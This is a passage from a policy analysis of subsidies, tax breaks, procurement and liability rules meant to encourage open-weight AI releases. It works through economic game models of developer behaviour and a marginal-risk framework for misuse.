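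Faster deduction would be worth much less. A company that deducts its $100 million immediately saves $21 million in tax this year. If it has to deduct $20 million a year for five years, starting now, it saves the same total, but at an interest rate of 8 per cent those savings are worth about $18 million today. The faster deduction therefore gains the company roughly $3 million. Congress restored immediate deduction for all domestic research costs in July 2025, so it has no faster deduction left to offer open developers. A government could still let them deduct more than they spent, as China does for research in general. An extra deduction of $100 million would save the developer another $21 million.

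The third possibility is to treat publication as a charitable gift. American law allows deductions for gifts to charities, but putting a file on a public website is not a gift to a charity. A developer could give the weights to a non-profit to publish, but the deduction for donated software is generally limited to the cost that the donor has not yet deducted, which is close to zero for a developer that has already deducted its training costs. Congress tightened these rules in 2004 because companies were claiming inflated values for donated patents.

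A new law could allow a deduction at market value, which would have the advantage of targeting models that closed developers have already trained and no longer need. But companies would have good reason to donate models just as they became worthless, and the tax authority would have little to check their valuations against because nobody trades such models. Every $100 million of claimed value would cost the public $21 million.

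Companies are also seeking tax breaks that do not depend on openness. In late 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to extend a 35 per cent credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, servers and parts of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). The extension would most benefit the companies that build the most data centres.

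### Grants, computing time and procurement

With a grant, the government chooses a recipient and pays before the work is finished. It can therefore support organisations that have no profits to tax, and can require recipients to release training data and code as well as weights. The government bears the risk that the model turns out badly or arrives too late to be useful.

Free computing time is a grant in kind. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computing power, data and models. Its pilot began in 2024 and has supported more than 800 projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. Nobel and colleagues list contributions including a government supercomputer and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the resource supports work on closed models too. They ask whether such a programme should run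 its own machines or pay cloud companies to use theirs. Paying cloud companies is quicker to arrange, but it sends public money to firms that already dominate the market.

Training a large model takes far more computing power than most research. Arcee used 2,048 of Nvidia's newest chips for 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours, to train Trinity Large, which is much smaller than the leading models. A programme that divides its machines among hundreds of projects is better suited to studying and adapting models than to training them.

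Governments can use their own purchases to create demand for open models. Ramaswamy and Perault believe that developers would open more models if the government signalled a preference for open ones. They also endorse the long-standing American rule that agencies should consider open-source and proprietary products on equal terms, which is different from preferring open ones. Hedlin more clearly supports a preference, saying that agencies that benefit most from running and customising their own models should prefer secure, capable American open-weight ones.

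Government purchasing may not reward the developer of an open-weight model, because the weights are free. An agency pays for hosting, adapting and maintaining the model, and any competent firm could win that work, including a cloud company that contributed nothing to training. Procurement would reward the developer more reliably if the government commissioned the model or paid for its release, as in Hedlin's advance market commitment.

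Under that scheme the government pays only on delivery and takes no shares in the company. Taxpayers avoid the cost of failed models, but a start-up must still raise the money to train its model, so the promise of payment helps only if investors believe it. Hedlin's budget of tens of billions of dollars is also very large by the standards of small developers. Twenty billion dollars would pay for a thousand training runs like Arcee's, although the frontier models he has in mind cost much more per run.

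The House committees' report suggests combining public computing power, shared testing facilities, federal purchases and possibly a prize competition. It also proposes finding a lawful way for American open-weight developers to train on the outputs of closed American models. If closed developers had to allow this for free, it would be a subsidy without public spending. Hedlin would have them sell the rights instead. Senator Jim Banks has also asked the Trump administration to devise incentives, according to GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*.

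### What governments already pay for

The clearest example of public money tied to full openness is an American award to Ai2. In August 2025, NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project that builds open models for scientists. Nvidia's share consists of technology, resources and expertise, according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*. Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* reports that the project lasts five years and that Ai2 is to release the training data as well as the weights. The project's new computing hardware is now running.

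The US Department of Energy supports open models mostly in kind. In July 2026 it announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific computing. According to Arcee AI (2026), Arcee finds the computing power and trains the model, while the department's scientists supply data, set realistic research tasks and check the results. For the wider programme, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) asks contributors for models with "transparent provenance", a stricter condition than open weights alone.

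European governments have mostly funded open software. France paid for work by the core developers of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, as part of its 2021 AI strategy, according to Smith and colleagues. The EU has also funded open models directly, providing $56 million according to a February 2025 Forbes report cited by Nobel and colleagues.

Chinese support is broader. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes cheap electricity for data centres, subsidies for model users, and millions invested in open-source AI by local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026) describe two voucher schemes. The table compares some of these programmes.

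| Programme | Public support | Who or what qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| NSF award to Ai2 | $75 million | Fully open models for science |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Data, research tasks and expert checking | An open-weight model for science |
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund | Over €24.6 million for more than 60 projects | Open-source software |
| Power discounts in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Up to 50 per cent off electricity bills | Cloud providers |
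| Computing vouchers in several Chinese cities | Up to 80 per cent of rental fees | Small and medium-sized firms |
| Model vouchers in Beijing E-Town, a business district | Up to 65 per cent off model services | Local firms that buy through an official platform |

The three Chinese schemes in the table reward building data centres and using AI, rather than publishing weights. They may still help open-weight developers by lowering their costs or bringing them paying customers, but ByteDance can benefit in the same way while keeping Doubao closed. Some older Chinese support was closer to a subsidy for openness. Hangzhou once offered up to 30 million yuan (then about $4.3 million) for each project on open AI platforms, computing hardware or core algorithms, Dai reported in *Hangzhou dangles up to 30 million yuan in AI subsidies*.

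### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Suppose a government offers a 25 per cent credit on the cost of open releases, and ten developers each publish a model that cost $100 million. The credit costs the public $250 million. If eight of the developers would have published anyway, the credit has produced only two more releases, at a public cost of $125 million each.

More generally, if each model costs K, the credit rate is s, and a share a of the releases would not have happened without the credit, then

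public cost per added release = sK / a.

In the example, s is 0.25 and a is 0.2. The public cost per new release would have been $25 million if all ten releases had been new, and $250 million if only one had been.

By this formula, a credit is the wrong instrument whenever a is smaller than s, because the public then pays more for each added release than the model cost to make. The government could have commissioned two models for $200 million, saved $50 million and chosen what the developers had to disclose.

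The money that goes to the other eight developers is not all wasted, because it moves from taxpayers to shareholders and some of those developers might spend it on a better model or fuller documentation. But the government has to raise it through taxes or take it from other programmes. If we count the full $125 million as a cost, an added release is worth subsidising only if its benefits exceed its other costs, including harm from misuse, by at least $125 million.

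Nobody has measured the effect of subsidies on open AI models. Luong, using Epoch AI's data, counts 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, and links the growth to state support. The American total rose from 213 to 622 over the same period. China's count grew much faster in proportion, but the United States added more models (409, compared with China's 305). Chinese developers also had commercial reasons to publish, and a shortage of computing power made outside help with their models more valuable. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of China's growth came from subsidies.

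The share is probably low for a general credit on open weights, since Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba have all published open weights without such a credit. It is probably higher for the NSF award. Ai2 was already publishing fully open models before the award, but it had no product sales to fund much larger ones.

A government could make its subsidies more likely to increase openness by paying for things that developers seldom publish. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections and release the code for training it (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). A public agency could fund training code or data in a similar way. It could also ask developers to bid the smallest payment they would accept to open a particular model. Some would exaggerate what they needed, but competition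 between bidders would limit this.

Ramaswamy and Perault also suggest that agencies that already fund research could require recipients to publish non-sensitive data and results under permissive licences. This could make available much material that would not otherwise be released openly, and at low cost, because the government was going to spend the money anyway. However, some researchers might decline grants that stopped them from commercialising their work.

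An advance market commitment raises the same problem of additionality. If Hedlin's performance criteria were low enough for Amazon's Ergo to meet, the government would pay for a model that is already available. If they were too high, nobody would deliver. The criteria would also have to rise as models improved, but predictably enough for investors to take the promise into account.

### Evidence from open-source software

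Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that public policy can increase openness. In 2012 the French government told its agencies to favour open-source software when buying technology. Frank Nagle compared France with other European countries before and after the change, and found that French programmers contributed more to open-source projects and that more technology start-ups appeared in France. A Europe-wide trend is therefore unlikely to explain these increases, although other French policies could have contributed.

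This supports the idea that government demand can produce benefits well beyond the agencies themselves. But the mechanism depends on features of software that AI models only partly share. A programmer with a laptop can fix one fault in an open-source program, and the maintainers can add the fix to everyone's next version, so thousands of small contributions accumulate. Training a large model requires one organisation to spend a great deal at once, and outsiders cannot easily merge their separately fine-tuned versions into a better original.

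Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund spent an average of about €400,000 per project, between 2 and 3 per cent of Arcee's budget for its Trinity Large model. That can pay a few experienced programmers to maintain an important library, the kind of support France gave scikit-learn, but it would not pay for a competitive language model.

The evidence from ordinary software applies better to supporting and adapting existing models than to training new ones. Luong reports that developers and hobbyists have uploaded more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which suggests that many people will contribute once somebody else has paid for the original training. Small grants for datasets, testing software or safer fine-tuning methods could therefore work much as they do in ordinary software. A procurement rule might also encourage local firms to adapt open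 models, even if it did not lead anyone to train a new one.

### Paying for safety research instead

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a tax credit for safety research rather than for openness. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 per cent credit on spending in eight fields, including alignment, security, bias and privacy. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that ARI was trying to get the credit into the 2025 budget package, but the law Congress passed that July did not include it.

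ARI argues that commercial pressure displaces safety work. Its main example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team researching how to control very capable AI, then disbanded the team less than a year later.

The requirement to exceed last year's spending is meant to encourage research that companies would not otherwise fund, but ARI's proposal does not specify whether the credit applies to all safety spending or only to the increase. Suppose a company raises its safety spending from $80 million to $100 million. A 25% credit on the full $100 million would cost the public $25 million for at most $20 million of extra research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $5 million.

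Comparing each year's spending with the last also rewards companies for varying their spending. A company that spent $100 million every year would get nothing after the first year, while one that alternated between $80 million and $100 million could claim every second year. A fixed baseline would avoid this. Companies might also relabel ordinary product development as safety research, since the eight fields include "human-AI collaboration".

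This credit would promote safety and disclosure, but it would do little for competition and give outsiders no new access to weights. Closed developers could claim it on the same terms as open ones. That makes sense if the aim is safer AI, because a closed developer's safety research can be just as useful to others once published.

Eyal and Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama, similarly object that developers keep the rewards of powerful AI while the public bears much of the harm. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, they propose tax rewards for safety research, credits for consumers who buy safe AI, and rising tax penalties for developers that do not comply, with the penalties funding public safety research. Unlike ARI's credit, which developers can ignore without owing anything, this plan would raise taxes on those that did not comply.

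The consumer tax credit is poorly suited to open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model for free has no purchase to claim the credit on, although a credit could cover hosting costs. The government would also have to decide which models are safe, and users could fine-tune a model to remove the safeguards that qualified it for the credit.

### A tax that rises with harm

The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah would tax harmful AI more heavily instead of offering subsidies. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he suggests scoring AI programs on indices of harm, such as how often they invent facts or how much copyrighted material went into their training. Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025), in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, would adjust the tax rate on a program's income according to its scores. Countries would levy the tax where the users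 are, because a company can easily move its servers.

Suppose a program earns $500 million a year, and its tax rate ranges from 10 per cent for the best score to 30 per cent for the worst. Moving from the worst score to the best would save the company $100 million a year, so it would gain from making that improvement if doing so cost less. The government would not have to prescribe how. Avi-Yonah thinks this is more flexible than the EU's fixed risk categories and faster than lawsuits, and mentions that Google's copyright dispute over scanned books took ten years.

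The law would treat the program as a legal person, like a corporation, so that it could be taxed separately from its owner's other business. A company would be fully liable for harm its program caused unless it placed the program in a separate corporate shell, and Avi-Yonah expects every company to use a shell. That could leave injured people worse off, because a shell with few assets is judgment-proof, like the small developer in the earlier example, and the tax would go to the government rather than to the victims.

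The copyright index could improve disclosure, because someone would have to inspect the training data to calculate it. But the tax authority might keep the findings confidential, as it usually does with companies' tax affairs.

This tax is hardest to apply to free weights. A tax of 30 per cent of a model's income raises nothing if the developer publishes the model and earns nothing from it. The developer does not know where the users are, and thousands of altered copies may each need a different score. A government could tax companies that host open models for paying customers, since they have income and records of use, but it would miss anyone who ran a model privately. Closed services would then pay for measured harm that went untaxed in privately run copies, so the tax could accidentally subsidise open weights, even when the models were dangerous.

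## How developers respond when openness is rewarded

The third premise is that public money or lighter liability would change what developers publish. Nobody has measured this for AI, so the most detailed arguments come from formal models called games, in which economists write down what each party earns from each choice and work out what a self-interested party would do. The results follow from the assumptions and the numbers have no real units, so economists can use a game to suggest which developers would respond to a reward, but not to estimate how many dollars that would take.

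### Paying developers to pass a threshold

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a developer and a specialist, a firm that fine-tunes the developer's model and sells the result. The developer chooses the model's openness, ω, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a value near 0 means a tightly closed service and 1 means a fully open model that anyone may use for anything. The government sets an openness threshold, θ, and a developer whose model falls below it pays a cost, p.

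This cost, p, could be a fine or the value of a lost exemption. If the law imposes duties on AI developers but exempts those whose models count as open source, as the EU's AI Act partly does, then p is the cost of those duties to a developer who isn't exempt.

The model performs at level α₀ when the developer finishes it and at level α₁ after the specialist has improved it. The finished product earns revenue equal to α₁. The developer's profit is

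U_G = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p,

where it pays p only if ω is below θ. If the model is closed, the developer receives a share δ of the revenue. If the model is fully open, it receives only the benefits of a good reputation, worth a fraction ε of the revenue. Between these extremes it gets a mixture. Documenting and releasing the model costs α₀ω, and running it for customers costs c(1 − ω)α₁.

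The specialist's profit is

U_D = (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cωα₁.

It keeps the rest of the revenue, pays to improve the model, and pays to run whatever the developer does not run. Improvements get more expensive as they get larger, and cheaper as the model gets more open. The specialist stops improving the model when a little more performance would cost as much as it earned, which happens at

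α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2.

If the model is almost completely closed, the specialist can barely improve it.

In the full game the developer and the specialist bargain over δ, but the table fixes it at 0.5 to make the arithmetic easier to follow. The table also uses ε = 0.15, c = 0.01 and θ = 0.6, and leaves out p, so the payment in the last row is the difference between the developer's two profits.

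| | Weak model (α₀ = 0.1) | Strong model (α₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Final performance if closed | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Final performance at the threshold | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| Specialist's profit if closed | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Specialist's profit at the threshold | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Developer's profit if closed | 0.049 | 0.49 |
| Developer's profit at the threshold | 0.037 | −0.25 |
| Payment needed to open the model | 0.012 | 0.74 |

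The developer of the weak model would open it for a subsidy of about 0.012, a quarter of its closed profit. The developer of the strong model would need about 0.74, one and a half times its closed profit. If a government offered every developer 0.74, it would pay the weak model's developer about 60 times what it needed, which is another example of the additionality problem.

Penalties work differently from subsidies. A penalty just above 0.012 also leads the developer to open the weak model, at no public expense, but no penalty leads it to open the strong one. A penalty of 0.3 would only reduce the developer's profit on the strong model to 0.19, which is still better than opening it. Above 0.49, the developer would lose money whether it opened the model or kept it closed, so it withdraws the model.

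An exemption has the same limit, because it can only cancel a duty. The developer loses 0.25 by publishing the strong model even if it has no duties, so the government would have to pay it at least that much in cash. In this example, lighter legal duties could lead the developer to open weak models but not strong ones.

That conclusion depends heavily on what it costs to release a model. The developer of the strong model loses 0.74 by opening it, and 0.6 of that is the cost of documentation and release, which Qiu and colleagues assume is proportional to performance. Uploading weights costs almost nothing, but careful testing beforehand may cost more. If release were free, the developer of the weak model would open it without any reward, and the developer of the strong model would need a reward of only 0.14. Policymakers would therefore need to know what release costs before they set a subsidy.

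Qiu and colleagues' own formula for the break-even penalty treats final performance as the same whether the model is open or closed. Its figure for the closed developer's income therefore includes improvements that the specialist makes only because it has access. The formula gives 0.13 for the weak model, which is about ten times too high, and 0.85 for the strong one.

The openness threshold θ matters as much as the payment. In this example the developer always stops at θ, because more openness would only reduce its profit. Opening the weak model to 0.3 would take a payment of 0.0025, and opening it completely would take 0.060, more than the developer's entire profit from keeping it closed. If the definition of openness costs developers little to meet, they will therefore open their models only that far, which fits the way developers publish weights but withhold training data.

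If the two firms can bargain over δ, a penalty may even leave both better off. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, the developer of a weak model keeps it closed and takes 53 per cent of the revenue. A penalty of 0.05 leads it to open the model to 0.6 and take 97 per cent of whatever it still charges for. Its profit rises from 0.048 to 0.058 and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109. Without the penalty, the specialist would be unwise to agree to 97 per cent, because the developer chooses how open to be after they bargain and could take that share while keeping the model closed.

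For strong models, however, Qiu and colleagues find that openness rules can at most transfer profit from the developer to the specialist, and they recommend adjusting penalties to performance. They acknowledge that they treat greater openness and performance as good. Their game leaves out misuse and harm, so the payments above are what it would take to get a model opened and don't measure the value of opening it.

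### When the developer fears losing customers

The developer in that game has no rivals and decides only once. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) adds a competitor and a second period. An incumbent developer sets a fee and a level of openness for its model. A deployer adapts the model, builds an application on it and pays the fee for each unit of use. In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the deployer may switch.

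Openness here covers everything a developer discloses that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, software tools and permissive licence terms. A model whose weights are unpublished is therefore partly open if it has a well-documented API. The fee is what customers pay to use the model on the developer's own machines. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its cloud.

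By disclosing more, the incumbent encourages the deployer to invest in the application now, but also makes switching easier later, because the deployer can reuse much of the disclosed material with the rival's model. Experience has the opposite effect. As people use the application, the deployer learns how the incumbent's model behaves and where it fails, and it would lose that knowledge by switching. If both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent when

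kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

Here Q₁ is use of the application in the first period, which equals its quality; k is how much the deployer learns from each unit of use; and η₁ is how open the incumbent was.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on k:

- In "Harvest", when k is low, it discloses everything, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the deployer leave.
- In "Defend", when k is higher, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile. The incumbent still charges the high fee but restricts openness so that switching is unattractive.
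- In "Dominate", when k is higher still, it charges a low fee to encourage use. The deployer then gains so much experience that the incumbent can afford to be fairly open and still keep it.

The table shows one point in each range, calculated from the paper's formulas and one of its example sets of values. The deployer earns 5 for each unit of use, before fees. The fee can be 2.5 or 0.5, and openness runs from 0 to 1.5.

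| Strategy | k | First-period fee | First-period openness | Quality, first period | Quality, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| Defend | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 |

Suppose the government requires full openness. A developer in Harvest already complies. One in Defend must disclose far more, which improves the application in both periods. But a developer in Dominate can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee to build up experience. It raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. In the example, its openness increases only from 1.41 to 1.5, while the quality of the application in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Quality in the second period rises slightly, to 14.1, but not enough to make up for the loss. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

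With these values, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range they consider. There the requirement reduces welfare, meaning the combined gains of the developers, the deployer and its users, by at most 9 per cent. Throughout the Defend range, from 0.192 to 0.237, it more than doubles welfare. The trap alone would therefore give a regulator who did not know k little reason to avoid the requirement here.

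The trap also disappears if even a little of the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model. A coefficient of about 0.005 on this carried-over learning is enough, compared with roughly 0.26 for learning about the incumbent's own model. Nobody has estimated either number for a real application. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating them by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model and then timing their work on another.

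A voluntary reward for full openness would have similar effects on any developer that accepted it. In the Harvest range, the money would be wasted. At k = 0.20, in the Defend range, opening fully would reduce the developer's profit by only 0.10, or about 1 per cent, so a small payment would achieve a great deal. At k = 0.26, the payment would have to be 1.7, and accepting it would push the developer into the trap. The case for subsidies is stronger here than for the strong model in the first game, because here the developer has an alternative to restricting openness that is nearly as profitable.

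Two assumptions make the trap less relevant to open-weight models. The first is that the deployer cannot run the model itself or buy the service from another company. If it could, an incumbent that published its weights under a permissive licence would struggle to charge the high fee, because anyone could host the same model for less. The second is that the rival is certain to enter the market. In an extension where entry is expensive, the incumbent may limit openness just enough to keep the rival out, then charge the high fee in the second period. A requirement that ends this exclusion can raise welfare, even after subtracting the rival's entry costs.

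### When a subsidy raises the price

Governments also subsidise the use of AI models, as Beijing E-Town does with its model vouchers. Suppliers may respond by raising their prices, so that they capture part of the subsidy. Economists call the share that lowers what users pay the subsidy's pass-through.

Suppose use of a model is proportional to what the deployer keeps from each unit, R + s − w, where R is the deployer's own revenue per unit, s is the subsidy and w is the developer's fee. The developer's income is then proportional to w(R + s − w), which is highest when w = (R + s)/2. Each extra dollar of subsidy therefore raises the fee by 50 cents and leaves the deployer with the other 50. Xu and colleagues cite a similar result in housing, where Collinson and Ganong found that more generous American rent vouchers raised rents but did little to improve homes or neighbourhoods.

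A developer can respond in a worse way than this, because it can change its openness as well as its fee. This example also uses Xu and colleagues' formulas, with a low fee of 0.8, a high fee of 2.5 and a subsidy of 0.5 per unit of use. At k = 0.185, the incumbent would choose Dominate without the subsidy, but the subsidy makes Defend slightly more profitable.

| | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
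|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| What the deployer pays after the subsidy | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| First-period openness | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Quality, first period | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Quality, second period | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Incumbent's profit | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Deployer's profit | 25.2 | 22.2 |

The fee rises by 1.7, more than three times the subsidy, and the model becomes less open. The developer keeps the deployer under either strategy, and the subsidy increases use under both. But the extra use at the high fee earns the developer more immediately, and this outweighs the extra second-period income a low fee would have brought. The government spends about 5.1, and everyone except the developer is worse off.

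A small subsidy can also do a lot of good. At k = 0.06, without the subsidy, the incumbent would choose Defend and openness would be 0.08. The subsidy makes current sales valuable enough that the incumbent stops trying to keep the deployer and discloses everything, so openness rises to 1.5. Both developers, the deployer and its users gain. Xu and colleagues point out that this does not prove a net benefit after public spending, although with these numbers the gain is many times the cost of about 9.2.

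Such switches happen only in small parts of the range, when k is between 0.050 and 0.066 for the good switch and between 0.180 and 0.187 for the bad one. Elsewhere the strategy stays the same and the deployer receives the whole subsidy, but only because Xu and colleagues limit the developer to two fees. A real developer could raise its price a little, as in the simple case above.

A subsidy for use is therefore an unreliable way to increase openness. The government could attach conditions, but Xu and colleagues warn that if it limited only the fee, the developer could still become less open, and if it required only openness, the developer could still raise the fee. They do not show that setting both conditions would work, and a developer might then refuse to take part.

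### Subsidies and the race between developers

Subsidies for openness would be a poor use of money if they also made developers less careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when a government changes the price of computing power, so its results are relevant to free computing time and other grants. In the paper's game-theoretic model, developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

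Cheaper computing power lets developers buy more of both. Let p now be a developer's performance and X the computing power it spends on safety. Its safety is

s = A × Xᵃ ÷ pᵗ,

where s is the odds of avoiding a disaster and t measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Performance itself grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power b. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies s by 2 raised to the power a − tb.

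For example, if a = b = 0.5 and t = 1.5, doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.84. Odds of 9 to 1 would fall to about 7.6 to 1, raising the risk of disaster from 10 per cent to nearly 12. If t = 0.5, the same doubling would reduce the risk. Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely exactly when t is greater than a/b.

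Subsidising only the more careful developer can avoid this if the subsidy is so large that rivals can no longer compete, because the favoured developer can then stop racing and spend heavily on safety. It can also work if the rival believes that safety is trivially easy. But Jensen and colleagues find that a moderate subsidy to a developer who is only somewhat more careful often reduces safety. The rival falls behind and cuts corners on safety to catch up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for it.

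Subsidising the less careful developer can even be safer than subsidising the more careful one. The developer that considers a disaster more harmful is less willing to sacrifice safety when it falls behind. Subsidising its competitor gives the developer more likely to cut corners less reason to do so. This result depends on the values assumed, and Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

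The results probably matter little for the award to Ai2, whose models are too far behind the leaders to make anyone race harder. They matter more for Hedlin's proposal to spend tens of billions of dollars on open-weight models near the frontier. His safety criteria would help with the developers who receive the money, but would not restrain a rival that feels pressure to catch up.

This is the only one of the four games that includes a catastrophe, but nobody in it publishes a model. Publishing weights would also help rivals, possibly by lowering their costs much as cheap computing power does. Anyone who downloads a dangerous model might cause a disaster, but in the game only the competing developers can.

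### Who pays for safety training

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies more ordinary failures. A provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and each agency can make such mistakes rarer by collecting more data for safety training.

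The provider's data help every firm, so it is often cheaper for the provider to collect them once than for each firm to collect its own. But the provider tends to collect too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates. For example, suppose the provider charges a flat subscription and gets half of the gains from each deal, while the firms still do some safety training of their own. If the usefulness of the data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount collected, the provider will collect a quarter of what would be best for the industry.

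Subsidising the provider's safety training may lead firms to do less of their own. Each firm in the game has a level of safety it is willing to pay for and tops up the provider's contribution to reach it. If that level is 100 and the provider contributes 40, the firm adds 60. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 70, the firm adds 30, and the product is no safer, although it costs the industry less to make. Tsoy finds that subsidising the firms would increase safety in this case. Subsidising the provider would increase it only if the firms had already stopped adding anything.

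An appendix covers the case where the firms could use an open-weight model instead. This gives them a better alternative, so the provider has to charge them less. The provider still does the same amount of safety training, because an extra piece of data is worth the same to its customers as before. But it might leave the market if fees fell too far.

A firm that actually switches to the open model loses the benefit of the provider's extra safety training. The firm makes up the shortfall only up to its own safety target, so its product is less safe only if the provider would have exceeded that target. Tsoy assumes the open model gets only basic safety training. A developer such as Amazon could do much more before publishing a model, but would have less commercial reason to because it couldn't recover the cost through access fees.

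Tsoy shows that if the law moves some of the existing liability for accidents from the firms using a model to its provider, the provider charges higher fees and safety does not change. An open-weight developer that charges nothing has no fee to adjust, so shielding it from liability would change who bears the loss.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The accidents in the main analysis damage the business that uses the model, so it wants to prevent them. A scammer who removes a model's refusals wants it to be harmful, so bargaining between a provider and its customers will not give him an incentive to restore them.

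### How the predictions compare with real releases

In the first game, developers open weak models and keep strong ones closed. Qiu and colleagues compare this prediction with models released up to 2024 and find that developers tended to keep more components of better-performing models closed. The comparison is rough because, for instance, they count Google's Gemma 2 as closed, although Google published its weights. The pattern could also have other causes, such as developers' growing worries about misuse.

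Two later decisions fit the prediction. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models under a permissive licence in August 2025 while keeping its flagship models closed. Alibaba published many Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max for its paid API. In both cases the company gave away models that would have earned it less than the ones it kept closed.

Meta's change of policy is harder to interpret. It published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own applications and an API. In the first game, a developer would do this if it thought its new model was good enough to sell. In the second, Meta might be moving from Harvest to Defend because it had started to value keeping its customers. Xu and colleagues mention Meta's decision as a reason to study openness, not as a test of their theory, and caution that differences in capability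 or marketing could produce similar patterns. MacCarthy reports that Meta also plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, so its policy may depend on the particular model.

Kimi K3's release does not fit the first game well. According to Xu and colleagues, the model performed close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in independent tests when Moonshot published its weights. With the settings used above, the developer of a strong model would open it without being paid to only if the reputational gain were worth almost as much as all the revenue from the finished product. Moonshot probably had lower release costs than the game allows, or other ways to profit, such as the fame and paid API revenue that Zhipu described.

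None of these companies is known to have published, or stopped publishing, because of a subsidy or a legal exemption. The EU's exemption was unlikely to influence the developers of the strongest models. It removes no duties for models with systemic risk, whose developers would need the largest reward in the first game. It also excludes companies that make money from the model, so to qualify they would have to give up some of the income that makes publishing affordable. A weaker model is more likely to qualify, but its developer may have been willing to publish it without the exemption.

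## Misuse of open models and their use in defence

Even if a subsidy or liability shield leads developers to publish more, the argument for it still depends on the fourth premise, that the harm from misuse does not outweigh the safety gained from the added openness. Much of the recent evidence for and against this premise concerns hacking, because government agencies test open models for it and because criminals and security teams already use them.

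### Marginal risk

A capable model can help somebody do harm, but so can a search engine or a chemistry textbook, so what matters is the marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure it against closed models and older technology, and propose six steps for assessing it. Suppose the threat is that a small criminal gang will use an AI agent to break into companies' networks and steal customer records. An analyst would then:

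1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A gang may depend on a free model, while an intelligence service has other tools.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Criminals already have free programs that search for software flaws, and some use closed AI models.
3. List the existing defences. Companies protect their networks in layers, so that one flaw does not expose everything, and many pay outsiders to report bugs.
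4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, for example by doing work that the gang could not do itself.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, perhaps by using the same models to find and fix flaws first.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had done this with open models, and judged the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already produced vast numbers of them and good defences were hard to find. The models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, and people with no photo-editing skill could use them to make such images.

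Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. The dangers in those studies may still be real, but the studies alone did not show that open models had increased them. The framework's creators admit that it offers no way to weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

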